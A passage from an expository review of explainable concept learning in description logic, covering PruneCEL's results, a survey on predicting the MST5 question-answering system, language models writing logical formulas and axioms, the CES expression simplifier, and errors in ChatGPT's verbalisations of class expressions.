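PruneCEL beats ⊤ on every problem. The paper's main reported result, an improvement of up to 0.55 over other learners, is weaker evidence because CELOE and DRILL had made little progress and never scored more than 0.04 above ⊤. The scores also appear to come from the same questions that PruneCEL learned from. Its best expression, with an F1-score of 0.96, uses 107 symbols to describe 26 correctly answered questions. At about four symbols per question, the expression may be little more than a list of those questions.

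### Can people predict the system?

For the survey, Zhang and colleagues chose two of the expressions for MST5, those with scores of 0.57 and 0.56, and had ChatGPT put them into sentences. For each expression, they picked five questions that MST5 had answered correctly and five that it had not. Participants read the explanation, the question and at least five recorded facts about the question, enough for a reasoner to decide whether the expression applied. They then predicted whether MST5 would be able to answer.

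Forty-one computer scientists each answered at least one of the 20 questions. The majority was right on 16 questions, and on 19 the answers differed significantly from random guessing. So on at least three of the four questions the majority got wrong, most people made the same mistake rather than simply being unsure.

The survey used only questions that the expression classifies correctly, so the 80% does not measure how well people can predict MST5. A reader who applied the expression perfectly would have scored 100% in the survey, but would repeat all of the expression's mistakes on the full benchmark. Its F1-score of 0.56 on QALD-10 implies that it misclassifies between 19% and 49% of the 394 questions, depending on how its errors divide between false positives and false negatives. By comparison, always answering "no" would be wrong on 31%. The survey therefore shows that computer scientists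 can usually apply a verbalised expression of about twenty symbols when given the relevant facts.

A group that saw the questions and facts but no explanation would have been useful, because some questions look hard to anybody and people might beat random guessing without help. Adding questions that the expression gets wrong would also have shown how often it misleads readers who trust it.

### Checking what a language model writes

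GPT-4 needed neither a knowledge graph nor a search to write its lists, and they read well. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that a concept separates the examples. In the kitchen example, a language model might propose "a place for cooking". Somebody would have to judge whether each photograph fits that description, and two people might disagree. A program can count the photographs that ∃contains.Stove covers, and would immediately detect that the expression fails for the appliance shop.

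A language model can also write the formula itself and leave the counting to a program. *INDUCTION* (2026) is a benchmark for this in first-order logic. Its checker tests whether each formula fits a set of small, fully specified structures, and counts missing or unreadable answers as wrong. No model led on all three tasks, and general-purpose symbolic searches with a fixed computing budget did not solve the benchmark. The benchmark also counts how many successful formulas are "bloated", meaning their syntax trees have over 25 more nodes than the intended formula's. A bloated formula may contain harmless repetition, or it may fit only the structures the model has seen, so the benchmark also tests formulas on new structures.

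The description logic that these models write for images is weaker than their ordinary prose. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four multimodal models one or five labelled images for each of two to four classes and asked them to classify a new image. The required explanations became increasingly formal, from none, through free text, lists of features and if-then rules, to description logic axioms. In the last format, the models had to write TBox conditions for each class and ABox facts about the new image, and explain how the answer followed from them.

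Average accuracy fell from 93.8% without an explanation to 90.1% with axioms. Most of the fall came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, whose accuracy dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.7 percentage points, and LLaMA 4 Scout gained 0.4.

The quality of the explanations fell more. On a scale from 1 to 5, the axioms scored 2.97 for logical coherence, against 4.84 for free text, and 3.10 against 3.69 for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the others. They scored almost as well as free text for avoiding claims that the image contradicts (4.40 against 4.46). Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues think the models had learned what such axioms look like but did not put useful evidence in them.

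Another language model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, gave these scores. Three researchers scored 192 of the cases for comparison, and their rankings agreed reasonably well with the model's on six of nine criteria. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well ordinary readers would understand axioms, although comprehensibility was one of the criteria. It also leaves automatic verification, the main advantage of axioms, to future work. Each model explained its own answer, and the axioms may not reflect how it reached that answer.

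Barua plans to fine-tune an open language model to imitate a symbolic reasoner, so that the model's concepts become verifiable. In a simpler combination that needs no training, the language model proposes expressions using the class names in the graph, and a program calculates their coverage accuracy and discards the bad ones. The language model then replaces only the search, and a poor proposal wastes one call to the reasoner.

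### Removing redundant parts

Some learners, such as TDL, write expressions that are far too long to read. Part of that length is repetition, which a program can remove without changing the meaning. Baci, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Simplification of OWL Class Expressions*, describe such a program, the Class Expression Simplifier (CES). It works through an expression from the inside out and applies rules like these:

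| Before | After |
|---|---|
| ∃contains.Stove ⊔ (∃contains.Stove ⊓ ∃contains.Table) | ∃contains.Stove |
| ∃contains.Stove ⊔ ∃contains.Sink | ∃contains.(Stove ⊔ Sink) |
| (Closed ⊓ Short) ⊔ (Closed ⊓ Empty) | Closed ⊓ (Short ⊔ Empty) |

The rule in the middle row works for "or" but not for "and", as the train puzzle shows.

Baci and colleagues tested CES on 200 expressions that TDL had learned from two chemical datasets. In the best cases, it shortened an expression by 86% and cut the time needed to retrieve its members by 90%. The paper gives no average for either. Simplification took 0.11 to 0.16 seconds on average, and 1.34 seconds for the longest expression, which had 4,284 constructs. An 86% reduction would still leave about 600 constructs, far too many to read. The gains are likely to be smaller for learners that produce shorter expressions.

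Each simplification rule preserves an expression's meaning, but Baci and colleagues do not prove that the whole procedure does. Instead, they checked it by comparing the members of the expressions before and after simplification. This check is worth repeating because the paper's pseudocode contains an error. When a class and its negation both appear in an "or", the pseudocode deletes both and keeps the rest. For example, it would reduce "contains a stove, or contains no stove, or contains a table", which is true of everything, to "contains a table". The released program may handle this case correctly.

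CES does not use the ontology. It can turn ∃contains.Stove ⊔ ∃contains.Appliance into ∃contains.(Stove ⊔ Appliance), but it cannot shorten this to ∃contains.Appliance, because that step requires the ontology's statement that every stove is an appliance. It also cannot remove a condition that only serves to fit two or three examples, since that would change which individuals the expression covers. A stronger preference for short expressions during the search can eliminate such conditions, with some loss of accuracy. Baci and colleagues measured length and running time but did not test whether people find the simplified expressions easier to understand.

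### Putting expressions into sentences

Most readers will want a sentence instead of symbols, and a language model can write one in seconds. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT's translations caused some of the participants' mistakes. One expression included ∃manifestationOf.⊤, which covers anything with a recorded "manifestation of" link. ChatGPT translated this as "something that has a type or form". Participants who looked for a type or form ignored the "manifestation of" facts they were shown and predicted the wrong result.

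The other expression contained ¬agent. ChatGPT explained an agent as a person or an entity with intent, which is a reasonable reading of the word but may not match the ontology's class. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends on a well-defined ontology. SUMO's Furniture class has a similar mismatch, since it leaves out shelves. A fluent sentence makes such a mismatch harder to notice because the reader no longer sees that "agent" is a technical class name.

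The published wording contains a third change of meaning. Part of the first expression covers answers located in some administrative territory that is not a country. ChatGPT changed this to a location that is not a country. A mountain whose only recorded location is Nepal fits ChatGPT's version but not that part of the expression.

Fixed templates would avoid such changes. A program that always writes "contains at least one X" for ∃contains.X preserves the expression's meaning, though its sentences become clumsy once several conditions are nested. To check a language model's sentence, one can ask someone who has not seen the original expression to translate the sentence back into an expression, then compare the examples that the two expressions cover. The two would give different answers for the mountain in Nepal.
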